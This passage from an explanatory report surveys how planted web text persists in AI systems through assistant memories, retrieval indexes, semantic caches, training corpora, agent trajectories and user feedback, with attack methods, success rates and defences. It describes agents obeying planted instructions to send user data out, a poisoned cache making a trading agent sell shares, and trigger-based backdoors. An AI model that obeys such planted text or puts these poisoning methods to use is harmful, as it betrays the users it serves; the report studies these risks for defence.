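The attackers broke in through faulty software, so they didn't need a language model to follow a planted instruction and save it. A write filter wouldn't have stopped them, because they could change the stored memories directly. Antipov doesn't describe a later session in which Muse acted on an altered memory. NebuSec reported the flaws to Muse's developers and says the developers had fixed them all by publication. The researchers could not reach other users' data, and they presented no evidence of attacks on real users.

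Two other Muse flaws became public in September, but neither report describes memory poisoning. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes one that let malicious software already running on a Mac take over the agent. Meta fixed it within a day. *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (Reuters, 2026) describes the other, which could have let an attacker into the private virtual machine that Meta gives each user.

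Some coverage of memory poisoning can make a hypothetical example read like a real incident. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes an example that Forcepoint, another company that sells security products, invented to explain the risk. In it, an assistant reads hidden text about a travel agency and recommends that agency a month later, when its user's flight is cancelled. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still presented the technique as something researchers were warning about.

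### Why victims might not come forward

A victim of memory poisoning may not notice it. If the assistant recommends the Alder kettle, the shopper gets a working kettle and a plausible reason for buying it. Unit 42's assistant booked the trip its user wanted, and the redirected agents in Wang and colleagues' tests usually finished their work normally.

For a case to become public, a user would have to notice a strange recommendation, open the memory settings, connect an entry with a page from weeks before, and tell someone who publicizes it. TechRadar notes that many people never look at what their assistant has stored. Microsoft says these attacks are harder to investigate because the effect appears outside the conversation where the attack began. Companies may not see much more than their employees do, since Columbus found that security teams had no central view of what Muse could access.

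A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose planted memories had misled 1,000 people, 5% of them noticed something odd, a tenth of those traced it to memory, and a tenth of the traced cases became public. The expected number of public cases would be

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5,

and if the cases were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about e^(−0.5), or 61%. With 10,000 victims, the expected number would be 5 and the chance of seeing none would fall below 1%. At these rates, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence against 1,000 victims but strong evidence against 10,000. The real rates are unknown, and if people notice less often than this, even 10,000 victims could go unreported.

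The rates also depend on the harm. Someone whose agent pays a stranger will probably notice the missing money and ask the bank about it, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise such a case. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against large thefts than against slanted recommendations, which the 31 companies in Microsoft's study were trying to plant.

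## Planted content in search indexes and answer caches

A shopper can delete the Alder note from her assistant's memory, but she usually can't delete planted content from a search index or an answer cache, because the service provider runs them and may share them among many users. Both hold copies that can stay in use after the seller corrects the original page.

A retrieval index stores the text of pages in short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector too and retrieves the passages with the closest vectors. Answering from these passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), a RAG system's collection is typically static, so someone has to curate it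 or update it periodically.

A semantic cache also compares vectors. If a new question's vector is close enough to an earlier question's, the software returns the earlier answer without running the model.

### A planted line that outlives its page

Suppose a search service revisits each page every 30 days, and its assistant keeps cached answers for seven days. With invented dates, the kettle example might go like this:

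| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The service copies Alder's page, including the hidden line, into its index |
| 3 June | The shop removes the line from its page |
| 30 June | A shopper asks for a good kettle; the index supplies the old passage, the assistant recommends Alder, and the cache stores the answer |
| 1 July | The service revisits the page and replaces the old passage |
| 6 July | Another shopper asks a similar question and gets the cached recommendation |
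| 7 July | The cached answer expires |

The planted line can influence shoppers for 34 days after the shop removes it. The effect can last at most R + C after the correction, where R is the time between refreshes and C is the lifetime of a cached answer, or 37 days here. This limit holds only if each refresh replaces the old passage and using a cached answer doesn't extend its lifetime. An assistant that also saves the recommendation in its own memory can keep it longer.

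An old copy may mislead a model even on questions it answers correctly unaided. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests for this by selecting such questions and adding one outdated document to the model's context.

### How planted pages reach the search results

Two attacks from 2024 showed that an index can carry planted text to a model. PoisonedRAG, by Zou, Geng and colleagues, succeeded with only a few texts, each written so that the search would find it and the model would then give the attacker's chosen answer. AgentPoison, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, targeted agents' memories and knowledge bases with records designed to be retrieved when a request contained a particular trigger.

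Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the search step separately in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They used 623 test questions and two public collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents). For each question, they added one, three or five documents written to match it. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each kind of document reached the top ten results in a search that combines word matching with similarity of meaning.

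| Collection | Planted documents per question | Planted document in top ten | Genuine evidence in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0 | 0 | 66.3 |
| SciFact | 1 | 100 | 64.7 |
| SciFact | 3 | 100 | 59.3 |
| SciFact | 5 | 100 | 54.7 |
| NFCorpus | 0 | 0 | 62.2 |
| NFCorpus | 1 | 88.9 | 60.7 |
| NFCorpus | 3 | 90.7 | 57.3 |
| NFCorpus | 5 | 91.0 | 55.1 |

One planted document was nearly always enough to appear in the results, and adding more mainly pushed out genuine evidence. Five planted documents made up only 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus, so the share of planted text in an index is a poor measure of the risk to a targeted question. BGE-small, a neural embedding model, gave no better protection and ranked planted documents in the top ten for 99–100% of questions.

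The attacker in these tests knew the whole question. For 162 of the longer SciFact questions, Sung and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only some of the words. When the attacker had two randomly chosen words from the question, the planted document reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, it did so 89.5% of the time. A kettle seller could guess several of the words shoppers use.

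Both collections are tiny compared with a web search index. The size of an index doesn't change how similar a planted passage is to a question, but a larger index has more genuine passages competing for the same ten places. The measured rates are therefore probably too high for popular questions on the open web, and may be more accurate for obscure questions or a company's internal documents. The rates also cover only retrieval, so they don't show how often a model would follow the planted text when genuine evidence appears beside it.

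A filter that rejects documents repeating nearly all of a question's words stopped the full-question attack. But Sung and colleagues found that filtering by shared words could also sharply reduce the quality of ordinary results, because good answers tend to share words with the question.

### Indexes that update continuously

Frequent refreshes remove planted text sooner after the source page is corrected, but they also bring in new planted text sooner. Checking each new item takes time, and a service that prioritizes fresh results may make an item searchable before the check is finished.

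Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured the trade-off between blocking poisoned posts and making new posts searchable quickly. They used a live index of 600 newsgroup posts and added poisoned posts while queries were running. When the checker fell behind, an index with no checks returned poisoned posts a median of 49 times. Checking posts only after they became searchable reduced this to 34, and hiding any post that hadn't passed within one second reduced it to 7. Checking every post before it became searchable reduced it to zero, but clean posts then took 6.3 seconds to appear.

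The deadline gives a simple bound:

time searchable without a completed check ≤ T + d,

where T is the deadline and d is the delay before the search stops returning a hidden item. With deadlines of 0.15, 0.3, 1 and 2 seconds, the median number of poisoned retrievals was 1, 3, 7 and 14. The cost was that clean posts also disappeared when the checker was slow, typically for about five seconds.

The bound doesn't cover poisoned posts that pass the check. The main comparison used a checker that was always right. When Xu and colleagues used a real detector, it caught 125 of 128 poisoned posts of the kind it was built for but only 4 of 64 of another kind, and it rejected 65 of 320 clean posts. Poisoned posts that the detector approved stayed searchable until the run ended. These runs lasted seconds, so they show how a deadline works but not how long planted pages survive in a commercial index.

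Besides the questions they were written for, the poisoned posts came up for 12–38% of others on the same topic, but for none of 40 unrelated questions.

### Taking a page out of an index

An operator who learns about a planted page can delete its passages without waiting for the next refresh. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, tested deletion in five vector databases. In 270 trials, no database returned the deleted entry among its top 40 results.

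Mukkuzhi and colleagues nevertheless argue that a deleted record still influences searches, because the average position of the top five results shifted after deletion. But the deleted record had been the top result, so another record had to take its place, which could itself shift the average. In their closest comparison, they deleted a similar record from outside the top five, so no top result had to be replaced. The shift is therefore weak evidence that planted text still has an effect after deletion.

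Removing a record from search results may leave its data on disk. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) found that databases typically just mark a record as deleted, and it recovered deleted vectors from the raw index files of three systems. This is a serious leak when the data is private. A planted passage is harmless while the search ignores it, but like a planted note it could return from a backup. Xu and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep a record of what they have withdrawn and to withdraw it again whenever they restore or rebuild an index.

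Operators also have to decide how much to delete. In one test by Xu and colleagues, three methods all eliminated the poison, but the collateral loss was about 83% when removing everything from the compromised source, about 43% when removing the affected batch, and zero when removing only the poisoned items. Removing only the poisoned items is best if the operator can identify all of them.

### How different questions come to share an answer

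A semantic cache saves more work when it matches questions more loosely. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (January 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues explained why this conflicts with security. They compared the cache to a hash function, which turns any input into a short key. A secure hash function gives very different keys to inputs that differ only slightly, which makes it hard to find two inputs that share a key. A semantic cache needs the opposite, because it is useful only when differently worded questions match.

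Their argument includes a lower bound on errors. Let h be the share of incoming questions that match a particular stored answer, and c the share for which that answer would be correct. Then

P(wrong answer, given a match) ≥ 1 − c/h.

If an answer is correct for 20% of incoming questions but the cache returns it for 25%, at least a fifth of the matches are wrong. Loosening the matching threshold increases the share of questions that get the answer, but not the share for which it is correct.

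Wrong matches are common even without an attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed three sets of real prompts with a fairly strict similarity threshold of 0.90. The benchmark counted the prompts as equivalent in only 16%, 14% and 53% of the matches, though some of the other reused answers may have been acceptable.

An attacker exploits loose matching by asking the service a question worded so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants, while its vector stays close to that of a question other people are likely to ask. The service stores the answer and later returns it to those people. The attacker needs only an ordinary account that shares a cache with the victims, and does not need to publish a web page.

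Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this with 50 ordinary questions. The planted entry matched 83–87% of them in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and 78–88% in Amazon's and Microsoft's caching services. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a user's question about market news matched a planted entry containing a tool call, and the agent placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

A model that retrieves planted text from an index may still ignore it or weigh it against other passages. A cached answer goes straight to the user without being processed again by a model that might reject it.

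### How long a cached answer lasts

Expiry settings for answer caches vary widely. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's service removes answers after 10 seconds by default. Amazon and Microsoft recommend limiting both the age and the number of entries but set no default. GPTCache keeps up to 1,000 entries and then discards either the oldest or the least recently used.

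When a cache limits its number of entries, how long an answer lasts depends on traffic. Wu, Wang and colleagues assume in their simulations that each user sends 40 requests every three hours. If every request created a new entry, ten users would fill a cache of 1,000 entries in 7.5 hours, and 1,000 users would fill it in 4.5 minutes. Real turnover would be slower, because requests that match an existing entry don't create a new one. If the cache discards the least recently used entry, a popular planted answer can survive indefinitely, because it counts as recently used each time a user receives it.

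An attacker can keep a planted answer in place despite its short lifetime, but only by repeatedly resending the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues succeeded in 82–89% of their attacks on the three cloud services, using the 10-second expiry on all three. Heavy traffic can interrupt the effect, though even occasional matches may reach many people when a topic is popular.

An operator who suspects poisoning can empty the whole cache and lose little except some computing time, because the model can generate the answers again.

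### Checking an answer before reusing it

The simplest protection is to give each user a separate cache, so that an attacker's entries can't reach anyone else. But most of the savings from caching come from different people asking the same things. Two defences from 2026 are designed to reject bad matches while keeping the cache shared.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a cache that checks the start of an answer before reusing it. When a question matches a stored one, a model generates the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar enough. An attacker can choose the wording of a question freely but has less control over how the model begins its answer.

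Liang and colleagues counted only attacks that had made the model produce the malicious answer. In the main tests, LaCache reduced the share of these attacks that reached a victim from 79–95% to 0–4%. One attack that supplied misleading background information got through 14% of the time. The cache still answered 85–93% of reworded harmless questions, compared with 95–100% without the check.

The defence's mathematical guarantee applies only if the malicious answer differs substantially from the genuine one and the difference appears in the opening. It doesn't cover small factual errors or normal answers followed by malicious content. When the attacker asked for a normal answer followed by malicious content, 17% of all attempts succeeded.

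The defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, published in September, examines the stored question instead. A poisoned question usually combines a paraphrase of the target question with extra text that steers the answer. The software removes parts of the stored question, k, and compares each shortened version, s, with the new question, q:

gain = max over s of sim(s, q) − sim(k, q).

The gain is positive when the software removes text an attacker added, because what remains matches the new question more closely. For an honest paraphrase, the gain normally stays near or below zero, since removing part of it makes it less similar to the question. Removing a harmless request for a brief answer can also produce a positive gain, so the software also checks whether the removed text seems to have shaped the stored answer. It rejects the match only if both checks give suspicious results.

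Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared the two defences on about 2,400 poisoned entries, allowing each to reject 5% of valid matches. The table gives the percentage of entries each defence blocked, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded from start to finish.

| Kind of attack | Blocked: LaCache | Blocked: deletion check | Succeeded: no defence | Succeeded: LaCache | Succeeded: deletion check |
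|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-looking question steering towards a wrong fact | 39.3 | 82.0 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer added to the question | 36.8 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 44.9 | 2.6 |
| Injected instruction with machine-tuned text | 100 | 98.2 | 91.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The attack in the first row, which Zhang, Yao and colleagues devised themselves, was the hardest for the deletion check. LaCache blocked few of those entries but still cut successful attacks from 30.0% to 5.6%. Many of the entries never produced the wrong answer, so letting them through did no harm. LaCache did worst in the second row, where the planted answers were wrong facts. Liang and colleagues mostly tested answers that differed greatly from the genuine one, which probably explains much of the gap between the two papers.

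The deletion check is also much faster, adding about 0.02 milliseconds to each match in this test, because it doesn't run a model. Its results depend on the embedding model. The table uses e5, and with three other models the check blocked 70.5–79.8% of the hardest attacks. When an attacker knew the victim's exact question and tuned the poisoned question to get past the check, 8.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 58.7% without a defence.

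### From a web page to a cached answer

In the dated example, a planted page reached the cache because an innocent shopper asked about kettles. The attacks described above didn't use this route. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took hidden instructions from work on indirect prompt injection, but even these entered the cache as the attacker's own questions.

*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on RAG systems. Some caches compare the question together with the documents retrieved for it. The documents are much longer than the question, so two different questions can look alike if they bring up similar documents. The attacker in this study has to submit a question, but a planted page that comes up in many searches might have a similar effect.

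Nobody seems to have published success rates for planted pages that enter a cache through someone else's question. The page would have to influence the first answer, the service would have to cache that answer, and another user would have to ask something similar before the cached answer expired. The seller can't control when shoppers ask, but a popular product page would get many chances.

The deletion check would probably miss such an entry because it relies on the stored question containing everything the attacker wrote. Here the shopper wrote the question, and the planted text is on the page. LaCache might catch the entry if the model can see the corrected page when it starts a new answer. But if the index still holds the planted passage, the new and cached answers may both open by recommending Alder, and the cached one would pass. A cache could reduce this risk by recording which pages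 each answer used and deleting the answer when one of those pages changes.

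## How text from the web reaches a model's weights

A planted instruction is much harder to remove from a model's weights than from an index or a cache. Researchers use the term "data poisoning" for placing content in training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour chosen by whoever placed it.

Web text can enter a model's weights at two stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses trillions of words, mostly collected from the web. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent, and developers increasingly train on records of what earlier agents did. The seller of Alder kettles has less control over training than over a memory store. A shopper's assistant can save the hidden line to memory in a single visit, but it reaches a model's weights only if someone collects the page, the developer's filters keep it, and training on it has an effect.

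### Tampering with public datasets

For years, most researchers studying data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get content into a dataset and studied what would happen next. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption on ten large public image datasets and found that it held.

These datasets were lists of web addresses, with a caption or a name for each image. Anyone who wanted to train on one had to download the images, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains had expired, and whoever bought them could put anything at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets.

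Their second attack targeted text in Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which developers use to train models. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. Editors typically revert vandalism within minutes, but someone who knew when the process would reach an article could change it just beforehand. The snapshot would then keep the false text even after editors corrected the live article. A search index would replace the false copy at its next refresh, but correcting the article doesn't change a model already trained on the snapshot.

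Carlini and colleagues didn't poison any dataset, and they knew of no real attack on data at this scale. After receiving their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint recorded earlier. These checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as resized images, and they can't detect content planted before the maintainers recorded the fingerprint.

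### From a comment box to a training corpus

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training corpus behind the Olmo models. Nearly everything else comes from general crawls of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outsider could add text to those crawls by commenting on other people's websites. For example, someone working for Alder might post a comment on a kitchen blog claiming that Alder kettles outlast all others.

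A crawler first has to copy the page. Common Crawl, the usual source for open corpora, saves the page's HTML as the server sends it, without running any scripts. Comments are normally part of that HTML. An extraction program then removes menus and other boilerplate and keeps what looks like readable text.

After extraction, the page must pass three sets of filters. The first applies simple rules about blocked sites, length, repetition and the proportion of symbols. The second keeps pages that a classifier scores as at least 65% likely to be in English. The third uses another classifier to score the quality of the writing, and keeps pages that reach a threshold that depends on their topic. The pipeline also removes duplicate documents, but this did not affect the planted comments, presumably because each was on a different page.

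Graf and colleagues ran this process on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release. They replaced existing comments in the saved copies, not on the real websites, with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then counted how many were left at each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
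| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5%, so the estimate is

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. To get n documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try n/0.0013 pages. For 250 documents, roughly the number that other researchers found sufficient to plant a backdoor (a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present), that comes to about 190,000 pages.

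The figure of 190,000 counts every page an attacker might try at random. Only about 6,500 of those would have a comment section, which isn't many for a network of automated accounts to post on.

However, the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. Because all the sampled pages came from a finished crawl, it also leaves out the chance that a crawler never visits the page or visits before the comment appears. In a separate sample from the same release, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) let people post without an account. An attacker who could use only those pages would need more than 800,000 attempts to plant 250 documents.

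The result also depends on one filtering pipeline, the open one built for Dolma 3. Large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, and they publish little about them. A developer who trains on many languages would skip the English filter, which removed about 60% of the pages that reached it.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit, since an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach it.

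Whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. The filters judge whole documents, so a false sentence is more likely to get through on a good page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival, because better wording doesn't help a comment on a page that would fail anyway. They suggest that developers remove comments before filtering or judge them separately from the article.

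### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that advertising fails as a route into training data, even though ad networks will put a seller's words on thousands of other people's pages for a fee. They examined more than a million advertising slots in the Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. Of those slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement arrives only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't do. The rest held images or fragments the researchers couldn't classify.

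The researchers also loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs scripts. Most slots then filled, but about three-quarters of them displayed the ad in a separate frame, whose contents the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but it was automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. Ad networks isolate their content for other reasons, so the protection for training data is a side effect. It covers only ads that networks place automatically. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page themselves.

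Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test the effect of this rewriting, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned documents that had already passed the filters, between 257 and 310 for each of four kinds of attack.

Rewriting almost completely removed unnatural text. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. In documents that paired a trigger with harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7%, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve what a text claims.

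If the two results combine simply, rewriting would lower the inclusion rate for such claims from 0.13% to about 0.09%. It would usually preserve the praise for Alder kettles but remove the trigger from a backdoor that depends on an exact string.

### Training on what agents collected

Developers of web agents need examples of browsing, and human demonstrations are expensive. Many therefore have a capable model, the teacher, try tasks on websites. They record the page content it received and the action it took at each step, then fine-tune (further train) a smaller existing model, the student, on these records. If a page tricks the teacher into making a mistake, the student may learn to repeat it.

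Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, call this environment poisoning. The attacker must control a page or tool that the teacher uses, but does not need access to the dataset or the training process. The researchers tested the attack on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses software tools to handle customers' requests in a shop, and one of those tools returned a planted instruction. In WebArena, the agent works on test websites, and the instruction was hidden in the pages. In both cases, the instruction was to send user information to an outside server.

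In the web test, other models labelled each record with a goal and discarded those that didn't make sense. The poisoned records that passed these checks made up 2.3% of the training set. The researchers then showed the student model the same planted instruction and measured how often it obeyed.

| Test | Student model | Poisoned records | Obeyed before fine-tuning | Obeyed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
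| Shop tools | Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 (5%) | 17 | 100 |
| Websites | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,242 (2.3%) | 41 | 91.7 |

The students' task completion rate also rose, from 23% to 44% with shop tools and from under 1% to 16% on websites, so a developer who watched only that rate would see an improvement.

The planted instruction was also present in the test, so the training made the student readier to obey that text when it met it again. This is a narrower effect than the word "backdoor" may suggest. A student trained on records from Alder's page would more reliably follow the page's hidden line on its next visit, but it wouldn't start recommending Alder kettles everywhere. For the attack to keep working, the page therefore has to stay online or the text has to appear somewhere else.

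The table's baseline is the student before fine-tuning, which could barely use the test websites. Fine-tuning may have made it follow instructions of every kind more readily by making it more capable, so a student fine-tuned only on clean records would have been a better baseline. Still, the jump from 17% to 100% with shop tools is probably too large for greater capability alone to explain.

In a second experiment, Boisvert and colleagues tested how many poisoned records an attack needs. They put the records directly into the training set, as a dishonest data supplier could, and used a harmless-looking phrase without any instruction as the trigger. With shop tools, 40 poisoned records among about 4,000 had no effect and 80 had almost none, but 100 produced the malicious action in 97% of tests. On websites, the effect first appeared at 225 records, or 0.5% of the data, and 454 records gave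 a success rate of 99%.

With thresholds this sharp, a single hostile page is unlikely to matter unless the teacher visits it often. Alder's shop would have to appear in hundreds of records, which could happen if the developer sends many agents to the same few shops but is much less likely if the agents spread out over the web. The teacher must also follow the planted instruction, because otherwise the record contains no bad example. In the web test, the teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024.

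Screening missed many of the poisoned records. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are language models that flag unsafe content. On the website data, the best one caught 69% of the poisoned records and flagged no clean ones, which would leave about 380 poisoned records in the training set. On the shop data, the highest detection rate was 21%, and that model also flagged half of the clean records. In both cases, the number of poisoned records left would exceed the thresholds above, though those thresholds come from the other form of poisoning and may not carry over exactly. Two of the four models caught nothing, which the researchers attribute to the planted instruction tricking the guardrails too.

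### Training on users' reactions

Companies also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hostile user can use this feedback to teach a model false answers without writing them. The attacker asks questions that make the model give a false answer some of the time, then gives the false answers a thumbs-up and the true ones a thumbs-down. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on a service that trains on feedback.

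The researchers simulated such a service with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Their main training set had 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. The false claims concerned invented animals, fake financial news and an insecure way of writing code. The model chose the false statement about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

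Two-option questions can overstate the attack's effect. A model that has only become unsure will pick the false option half the time, so 51% is weak evidence that it has learned the claim. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news, even when they raised the attacker's share to 40% of 5,000 examples. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim 16% of the time. By contrast, the model wrote the insecure code in 60% of open programming tasks after the standard attack with only 200 poisoned examples. It could already write the code both ways, so feedback only had to change which version it tended to produce.

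A preference for Alder kettles resembles the code more than the invented animal, since any shopping assistant already knows how to recommend a brand.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. The training method also mattered. With DPO, another common method, the researchers report effects of only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. They call the results comparable, although 11% is far below the figures for their main method. They didn't test a commercial service, which might limit how much one account can contribute.

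This attack does not use web pages. A page could still contribute indirectly if a line planted on it led an assistant to recommend Alder and the shopper, pleased with a quick answer, gave it a thumbs-up. None of the experiments measured how often ordinary users would rate such answers positively.

### Models that learn while in use

An agent could skip these collection stages and update its weights from whatever it reads. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tested what such a learner would absorb by feeding three small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) a stream of true and false claims, some about invented people and some about real facts. The models learned through an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed model. An attacker only needed to be able to submit claims.

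Several recent methods train a model on the most surprising inputs, meaning those it predicts least well. This helps the model learn new information, but it also favors lies about well-known facts, which are surprising too. In the main experiment, lies made up 30% to 50% of the new claims in the runs described in most detail. A learner that selected the most surprising claims learned nearly every lie about facts it had known, and 68% to 86% of lies about invented people. A learner that selected claims at random learned slightly fewer of the lies about known facts, 89% compared with 99.5%.

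Checking for damage to what else the model knew didn't filter out the lies, because a lie about one fact hardly affects the model's other knowledge. Requiring a judge to approve each claim did help, roughly to the extent that the judge was accurate. With a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, the models absorbed about 17% of the lies about known facts. Real language models judged cautiously and also rejected many true claims that had no source.

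Metales and Grabenheinrich then let the system look up a trusted source for claims that contradicted the model's existing beliefs, which brought the figure down to about 8%. But when the attacker had planted matching sources for 30% of the lies, the system did worse than the judge alone. On the open web, a seller who can publish a claim about kettles can usually publish a second page that supports it.

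Learners often failed to repeat even absorbed lies when the questions were reworded. The surprise-driven learner repeated 98% of the lies about known facts when asked in the original wording. When the researchers rephrased the questions, the learners they compared gave the false answer in at most 37% of cases. A note in a memory store doesn't have this weakness, because the model reads it again each time.

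A change to the weights can also be temporary. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied chat services that adjust an adapter after each message and discard it when the session closes. They compared sessions in which the model learned from a hostile user's messages with sessions in which it received the same messages without learning. Learning made four open models comply with a harmful request more often, by an average of 13 percentage points for a single answer. The user needed only normal chat access. The effect ended with the session, so this kind of learning is less persistent than a note in a text file.

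No deployed agent appears to be publicly known to update its weights directly from the pages it reads. Cursor's Composer is the closest known case, but it learns from users' reactions to its code. A coding agent's sessions can include documentation from the web, so planted text might influence what Composer does and, through users' reactions, what it learns. Nobody seems to have published evidence that this has happened.

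### Has planted text already reached commercial models?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of Russian websites called Pravda in a third of their answers to relevant questions. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently mainly for AI systems. News coverage such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to the chatbots' training data. But NewsGuard's report also mentioned search engines connected to chatbots, and a chatbot that finds a Pravda article through search can repeat it without having trained on it.

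A search service can drop the Pravda sites from its results, but that would not remove claims from a model's weights.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the training explanation in a small audit and found little evidence for it. They think chatbots refer to such sites mainly in data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. Their design can't completely separate the two causes, because every chatbot they tested could search the web and decided for itself when to do so, as they explain in an appendix. A chatbot that can search may not do so for every answer. In the data analyzed in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), 15.6% of answers from models in search mode involved no recorded search.

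Two studies from autumn 2026 also point to search. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. A citation is fairly direct evidence of retrieval, though it doesn't rule out that training also affected the answer.

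*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from GDI, an organisation that monitors disinformation, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI deliberately chose questions on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably far lower.

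The best evidence that political text from the web has reached commercial models' weights comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other pages, so a developer who blocked the official sites would miss it.

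To check whether commercial models had trained on such text, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the corpus. When the researchers repeated the test with newer models, the rate was higher. An exact completion is much better evidence of training on the text than a pro-government opinion, which a model could pick up from a search result or from ordinary Chinese writing.

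The team also trained a small open model further on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. This shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it makes up a much smaller share of a real corpus than it did of the text in this experiment.

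Waight and colleagues believe that this text's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, a by-product of propaganda aimed at people. The text consists of opinions and stock phrases and contains no instructions for an agent to carry out.

The amount of such text varies greatly by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another open corpus, for articles from state media. In English, outlets under editorial control supplied 39% of those articles in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so the controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Much of the recent shift happened because independent publishers blocked crawlers, which removed their articles while the controlled ones stayed.

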